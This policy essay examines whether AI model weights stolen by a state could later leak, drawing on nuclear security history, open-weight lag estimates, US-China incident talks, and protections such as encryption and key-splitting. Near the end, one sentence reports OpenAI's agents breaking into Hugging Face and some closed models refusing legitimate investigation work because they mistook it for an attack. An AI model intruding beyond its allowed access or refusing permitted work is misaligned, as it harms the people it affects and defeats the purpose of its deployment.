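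In one respect, weights are easier to keep from an enemy than cyber weapons. An exploit has to run on the target's machine, where the target may capture it, but a model can help plan an attack while staying on the state's own computers. An enemy who wanted the weights would have to get into the building or network where the state kept them.

Looters might not realise they had taken AI weights, like the Iraqis at Tuwaitha who wanted only the drums that held the uranium. Looters at a computing centre would probably want the valuable chips, and might wipe the drives or sell them to somebody who never looked at the contents.

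### When a stolen model stops being special

Uranium that a thief hid in 1993 is still dangerous, but a stolen AI model adds to the danger only until somebody publishes an equally capable one that anyone can download.

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the lag averaged four months on its index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a lag of four to seven months in the ability to attack computers, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones on short hacking problems and simulated company networks. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, matched GLM-5.2, released in June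 2026, with a closed model from December 2025 for general ability and one from February for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for hacking, from October, of six to seven months.

The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have used poorly hosted copies of the open models. The British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict when open models would match the big jumps it saw in two closed models that April. All these measurements start from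 the day a closed model came out, so a spy who stole one before its release would have it for longer before open models caught up.

The gap also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call open-weight release a deliberate, state-backed Chinese strategy, but they also find that its money-making stage has begun. Alibaba already sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. If other companies did the same with their best models, a stolen copy could stay ahead of open models for years. However, publication has strong supporters. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights.

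Several of the historical leaks would have mattered much less if the gap between developing a capability and its becoming widely available had been short. Smirnov had been stealing for about six months and still had no buyer when the police found him. Schneier thinks the thieves had the Shadow Brokers' files for three years before anyone published them. Goosen made his offer nine years after the programme's stocks were supposedly destroyed. With a seven-month gap, Smirnov's uranium would have been nearly worthless when he was arrested, and the others would have had nothing worth selling.

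### A rough probability

Suppose that a state holding stolen weights has a 3% chance each year of a crisis as serious as the Soviet coup, which means about one in 33 years. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a copy escapes in such a crisis, and that a stolen model stays ahead of the published ones for seven months. For a single theft, the chance that the model escapes while it still matters is:

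0.03 × 0.10 × 7/12 = 0.00175, or 0.175%

The risk over seven months is about one in 570. If the state kept its stolen weights current, the seven-month limit would no longer apply and the risk would be 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. Staying current would take a new theft roughly every seven months. The long-term risk therefore depends on whether the state can steal repeatedly, which is harder if AI companies tighten their security after the first theft. If three states each kept a current copy, the yearly risk would be about 0.9%.

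Only the seven-month lead rests on measurements, and the two probabilities are guesses. Because the formula multiplies all three inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the most important input is the one that we know least about:

| Input | Low guess | Used above | High guess | Risk per theft, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis | 1% | 3% | 10% | 0.06% to 0.58% |
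| Chance of escape in a crisis | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.02% to 0.88% |
| Months ahead of published models | 4 | 7 | 14 | 0.10% to 0.35% |

The chance of escape in a crisis has the widest range. The low guess fits the record of Soviet warheads, none of which is known to have gone missing. The high guess fits things that were easier to take, such as the uranium at Russian factories and the explosives at Al Qaqaa. Weights are easier to take than either, so 10% may well be too low.

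The calculation also leaves out escapes in quiet years. The United States has lost hacking tools at least three times since about 2013 without any collapse, through the Shadow Brokers, Schulte and Williams. It had many tools and thousands of people working with them, so a single file with a few dozen custodians should be much safer. But even if the chance of an escape in a quiet year is only 1%, the yearly total becomes 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 10% = 1.27%, and about three quarters of that comes from quiet years. An escape is more likely during a collapse, but quiet years are far more common.

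A long crisis might lower the risk a little. Hackers who were no longer paid would stop stealing new models, so the copies in the computing centre would already be going out of date when the guards left.

All these figures are for an escape. To carry out an attack, someone would still have to get the file and be able to use it.

### Would anyone need the leaked copy?

The strongest reason to doubt that this route matters much is that there are easier ones. A group that wants a capable model without safeguards can download one today. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack. American agencies say that six Chinese firms have copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's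 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). When such firms publish the resulting models, those abilities spread without anyone stealing weights. If published models keep trailing the best ones by about as much as they have recently, one will almost certainly match today's best within about a year, whereas the yearly chance of an escape in the illustration above is around 1% or less.

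So the leaked copy matters mainly in the months before a published model catches up. But AISI treats that lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A secret escape would shorten that time without the defenders knowing. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer couldn't watch, ban or report somebody running a leaked copy.

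A state might also guard its stolen model closely because it may not get another chance to steal one. Banerjee notes that AI companies would probably improve their security after a theft. This is a good reason to expect few copies, but the state would have stolen the model to use it. A warhead can deter an enemy while locked in storage, but a model is useful only when it is running, and each new use tempts the state to give somebody else access. States can also fail to protect tools they value. The CIA let staff share administrator passwords on the network where they built its hacking tools.

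A group without laboratories might gain little from the weights. Aum Shinrikyo released a harmless strain of anthrax. A good adviser might have told the group so, but advice would not have given it the practical skill to grow and spread a dangerous strain. This objection is strong for biological and chemical weapons but weak for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. Even for cyberattacks, AISI's longest published test gives some reassurance about models whose weights are already public. The test simulates a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no human defenders.

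Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. AISI says that its hacking results cannot be extended to other abilities, and CAISI found only that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. A stolen model might therefore stay ahead for longer in biology, where an attack could kill the most people, though a model is also least able to replace practical laboratory skill there.

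## Could a state's stolen AI weights be secured by cooperation?

No state has admitted holding stolen AI weights, so no other government has been able to offer publicly to help guard them. The closest existing cooperation is a September 2026 agreement in which the United States and China promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and it is unclear whether a lost model would count as one. The best-known published strategies aim to deter rivals, keep weights away from terrorists or stop development altogether, rather than help a state secure weights it has stolen. The best guide to whether such help could work is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which removed, destroyed, guarded and counted weapons and paid the people who knew how to make them.

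### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal. Five days later, Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely, though the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

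According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would carry prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how the alerts would work. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an incident, and gave a stolen model as his first example of what might count.

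Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected other triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. On Chan's view, a leaked model would become an incident only after someone had used it to cause such harm.

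A state that reported the loss of a stolen model would also be admitting the theft. It could try to avoid this by saying only that a capable model had escaped, but the developer would probably soon recognise it. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need rules at home requiring AI companies to report incidents. Those rules would not cover an intelligence service that kept a stolen copy in its own building.

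The channel may still help, because governments that already talk can more easily raise a leak with each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit had produced no formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments should talk regularly. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers how militaries use AI models, and doesn't affect who can copy them.

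### Removing or destroying a file

When an American team flew highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, thieves there could no longer steal it. Taking away a disk of AI weights would leave any other copies in place. The original developer could confirm that the file was the stolen model by comparing it with its own, and destroying the disk would then be simple, but nobody could show that it held the last copy.

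In South Africa, inspectors could balance the uranium that went into the enrichment plant against what came out. They could not do the same for copies, since one download can produce any number of files. The inspectors would have to search for copies, and a search that finds nothing is worth little if it was unlikely to find anything. Suppose they begin by thinking there is an even chance that the government has kept a hidden copy:

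| Chance that the search would find a hidden copy | Probability of a hidden copy after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9% |
| 10% | 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47% |

Searching a whole country for a pocket-sized drive is much more like the second row. The inspectors would end up almost as unsure as when they started.

If the weights had only ever been on one computer, and that computer had kept a tamper-proof log of everyone who read them, inspectors could check the log. But the log would have to begin on the day of the theft, when the weights were passing through whatever machines the hackers had used, and few hacking units would keep such a record. Without one, even an honest new government might mistakenly believe that it had destroyed every copy.

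### Declaring what you deny having

Nunn-Lugar began with weapons that everyone knew Russia had, but a government that has stolen AI weights has strong reason to deny it. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to the head of the chip company Nvidia of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether or not the accusations are true, a government is very unlikely to admit stealing a model and then ask the victim's country for help storing it.

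South Africa partly solved a similar problem. In 1991 it declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium without saying that it had come from bombs, and inspectors later agreed not to ask which foreigners had supplied the programme. Governments could similarly agree on how to protect all their most capable AI models without asking where the models came from. A state that had stolen a model could then apply the rules to its copy without disclosing it. Outsiders couldn't check that it had, but its leaders would have good reason to comply because a leaked copy could harm them too.

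The history of nuclear inspections suggests how well such an arrangement might work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe a system in which inspectors monitor declared sites using seals, cameras and operating records. (This is David Allison of Yale, not the Harvard author of *Nuclear Terrorism*.) The system largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991, and North Korea soon exposed similar gaps. Governments gave inspectors wider powers only after these failures, and Allison and Herzog find that other improvements to detection also followed failures.

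They represent the contest between hiding and finding as a single number, a country's ability to evade detection minus the world's ability to detect it:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index starts at −30, with P at 20 and D at 50, which means the detectors are ahead. The numbers are placeholders for a judgement that most experts share, and the paper uses them to explore what happens if AI helps those who hide faster than inspectors improve. The detectors' lead depends on physics, because making uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants or gives off traces that sensors can pick up. Assembling a weapon from finished material can be done in a small laboratory and is much harder to see. A thief who copies weights skips the conspicuous stage, since the original developer has already done the training, so the index for a hidden copy would probably start well above zero.

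The chips that run a stolen model are easier to find than its weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to track high-end AI chips much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments and adding features that reveal a chip's location. This could show where somebody might run a stolen model, but not which model the chips were running. It is also less useful for small numbers of chips, and a one-terabyte model needs only eight.

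### Guarding the file and paying its custodians

Russia accepted American fences because it could not afford its own. A state rich enough to run a frontier model can buy its own security equipment, and if its hackers have broken into an AI company, it already knows a good deal about how intruders work. It may still be careless, as the CIA was with its own hacking tools. Much of the advice it would need is public. RAND's recommendations include keeping weights in a few places, reducing the number of people who can read them and watching for disloyal staff. Outside help would matter most if the state collapsed and somebody had to keep looters out of its computing centres, as American troops failed to do at Iraq's nuclear site in 2003.

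Paying the staff is probably the measure that carries over best to AI weights. It doesn't depend on finding every copy, because it gives the people who might make or sell one a reason not to. It is also cheap. If fifty engineers had access to the weights, paying each of them $300,000 a year would cost $15 million, about 5% of what Congress gave the Nunn-Lugar programme for 2026. The engineers could do useful civilian work and many companies would want to hire them, whereas Soviet anthrax specialists often had to leave their profession. The people who look after the weights are also the most likely to know how many copies exist.

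The offer would have to be ready before the collapse. In Iraq, the United States announced a jobs scheme for weapons scientists about eight months after Saddam Hussein fell, and by then it had become dangerous to be seen working with Americans. Models with published weights have recently trailed the best closed models by less than eight months, so a similar delay would leave the custodians unpaid for the whole period in which their copy was most valuable.

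Before a collapse, a government would treat an offer to its engineers as recruitment by a foreign power, with some justification. Russia allowed Western grants partly because it could not pay the scientists itself. A stable state holding stolen weights would have no such reason, so outsiders could only prepare quietly and publish their terms when the state began to fail. An engineer could also accept the salary and keep a copy of the weights. Good pay did not stop Peter Williams, a manager, from selling his company's hacking tools to a Russian broker.

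Paying the engineers who look after a stolen model would be paying them to keep it safe, and they need not be the people who stole it. People might still reasonably object that this rewards hackers for a theft, but Western governments employed Soviet scientists who had worked on far worse things.

### Locking the file

Cryptography offers some protection that the Nunn-Lugar programme did not have. The owner can encrypt the weights so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can turn them back into a working model. A typical key is 32 bytes long, which makes it impossible to guess, so anyone who copied only the encrypted file would have a terabyte of unusable data.

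The model has to be decrypted to run, so the next step is to control where that happens. Some modern chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that the computer's own administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Before it receives the key, the chip proves to a separate key server that it is an approved chip running approved software. If somebody copies the file to a rented server, the key server will not send the key. This method, called hardware binding, is only as secure as the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections in the laboratory, usually with physical access to the machine. During a collapse, the thief might be the person in charge of the machine room and have the same access.

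The state can also divide the key so that no one person has it. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian gets one other point on the line. Any two custodians can redraw the line and read off the key. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Using a suitable curve instead of a line raises the number of custodians needed to three or more.

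How many to require is a difficult choice. Suppose there are five custodians and that in a crisis each has a 10% chance of being willing to help steal the model and a 70% chance of being reachable when the government needs him:

| Custodians needed | Chance that enough would steal | Chance that the government can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
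| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Nuclear planners have the same problem. The political scientist Peter Feaver, quoted by Tertrais in Sokolski and Tertrais, describes a conflict between always being able to fire a weapon when properly ordered and never firing it otherwise, and says that procedures tend to favour "always". A state that relies on an AI model mainly for research can accept more risk of being locked out, so it could require three or four people. The table treats custodians as independent, but in a coup they may not be. In August 1991, three senior officials acting together took over the Soviet launch consoles.

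Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups that nobody remembers. It takes a moment, whereas wiping every disk could take days. This comes closer than any other measure to ensuring that no usable copy remains, but only if no unencrypted copy exists and nobody has kept a second copy of the key. South African officials carefully locked up Project Coast's disks, but papers from the same project were still at a private house.

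Someone also has to decide to destroy the key, and in a crisis the person with that authority may be under arrest or hoping that things will improve. The state could avoid depending on that person by making the key expire, so that the model would stop working unless the custodians renewed the key every week. The Soviet launch system did the reverse, passing authority down to the military if the president's console sent no signal. Its designers feared that the weapons would not fire, but for a stolen model the greater danger is that it keeps working for the wrong people.

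### Who must install the locks, and when

The United States was slow to put locks on its own warheads. In 1960 a congressional committee found that all that protected American nuclear weapons in Europe from theft or misuse was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The government then introduced permissive action links, coded devices that stop a warhead from working without authorisation. But in the early 1980s about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks.

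Encryption is much quicker to install than a warhead lock, since a computer can encrypt a terabyte in hours. It is also stronger in one way, because a thief could take apart a locked warhead for its uranium or plutonium, but an encrypted file is useless without the key. However, encryption doesn't protect against unencrypted copies made earlier, a problem that doesn't arise with warheads because soldiers can't copy them.

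So when the weights are locked matters more than how good the lock is. The developer can encrypt its weights and bind them to its own chips before any theft, which might leave a thief with a useless file. If a state steals a working copy, only that state can lock it, and it has to do so before its staff make their own copies. Foreign helpers who arrived after its government fell would be too late. Even locks applied in time have limits. Sokolski warns that people with enough authority or access can override or bypass nuclear protections, and officials who approve chips for a key server can do the same with locked weights.

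### Should you help a rival protect what it stole?

American officials have argued about a similar question for decades, because a lock that makes a foreign bomb safer can also make it easier to deploy. In the early 1970s the United States secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons, including ways to control their use. American law restricted sharing designs, so officials used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, revealed the arrangement in 1989.

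China asked for help with warhead locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away too much about American weapons. American officials had the same argument over Pakistan after September 2001. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that many government experts wanted to share the locks because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most exposed to terrorists. Others feared Pakistan would learn too much from them, and lawyers thought sharing them would be illegal. Pakistan was also reluctant, suspecting that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons. The United States instead spent nearly $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training.

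Only some of these objections apply to AI weights. Encryption and key-splitting have been public for decades, so explaining them would reveal little. The fear of a hidden switch fully applies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in chips it sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A state that distrusts American chips for ordinary use would not let them control whether its secret model could run. It would have to build the locks itself, as France did, and outsiders could do little more than give advice.

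Cooperation raises a further objection that hardly arose with France. Locks that keep thieves away from a stolen model would also keep out the American intelligence services, which might want to find it, study what the rival had done to it or destroy it. They would have to give up some of that access to reduce the risk of a leak. If the model were only a few months ahead of published ones, the access might be worth more than the reduction in risk.

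Help might also encourage theft, by making stolen weights safer to own. If it halved the chance that a stolen model would escape but led to 10% more thefts, escapes would still fall by 45%, since 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Thefts would have to double to cancel the benefit, though they do other harm, so the true break-even point is lower. But it seems unlikely that a government deciding whether to steal a model would care much about whether it could get advice on storage. The legal and political obstacles are more serious. The company that owned the model would want the copy deleted, and American politicians would be reluctant to defend helping to protect it.

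### Deterring rivals or stopping development

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, would rely on two different measures, the first of which is deterrence. They think any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

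Deterrence works on leaders' intentions, but leaks happen without leaders intending them. A threat could still make them more careful. For example, a government might announce that it would hold a state responsible for any attack that used a model leaked from that state. To carry out the threat, it would have to know where the leak came from. A developer may be able to recognise its own stolen model, but that would not tell it which of several thieves had lost a copy. Sabotage also makes stolen weights harder to secure, because a state that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to keep spare copies elsewhere, and it has to guard each one.

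The second measure, nonproliferation, fits this problem much better. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every nation has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, even while the great powers compete. They want states to track chips, protect model weights from "rogue actors" and get AI companies to detect and block malicious use. That shared interest is the strongest argument for cooperating over stolen copies, because a leak from China could harm Chinese people as easily as Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They class patching known flaws in developers' computers as a well-defined technical problem, but dealing with insiders and ideological leaks as an open-ended one.

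Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want to go much further. Their 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model and monitors large groups of chips. These limits would reduce the reward for stealing future models, since there would be fewer of them.

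The treaty would do less about copies that a state had already stolen, and could make them matter for longer. If it stopped companies from training better models, a stolen model might stay ahead of the published ones for years. Monitoring chips would help, but the draft sets its threshold at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and eight similar chips with more memory, which would fall below that threshold, could run a one-terabyte model. The treaty also looks politically unlikely. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

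### Published models and the first theft

The most damaging objection to cooperation is that negotiating over a secret copy is pointless when anyone can soon download a published model that is just as good. Defenders of open weights add that published models help the victims of attacks. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some closed models refused to help investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so the company used open-weight models.

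The objection is strong against any programme that starts after a theft and deals with one model at a time. Even removing Syria's declared chemicals took nine months, and negotiators who worked that fast would probably finish after published models had caught up with the stolen one. The objection does not apply to an arrangement that covers whatever model a state is running at the time, or to automatic measures such as expiring keys. It is weaker in biology, where it is unknown how long published models take to catch up, and it would fail if the leading companies stopped publishing their best models.

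Preventing the first theft avoids most of these difficulties. The developer knows what it owns, can limit the number of copies from the day it finishes training and doesn't need a rival's consent. Hardware binding is also more useful before a theft, because the developer can install it before anyone hostile has the file. Prevention protects equally against a state that would guard the weights well and one that would lose them. It still requires cooperation, but between a government and companies under its own laws, since RAND thought in 2024 that companies would need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable state hackers.
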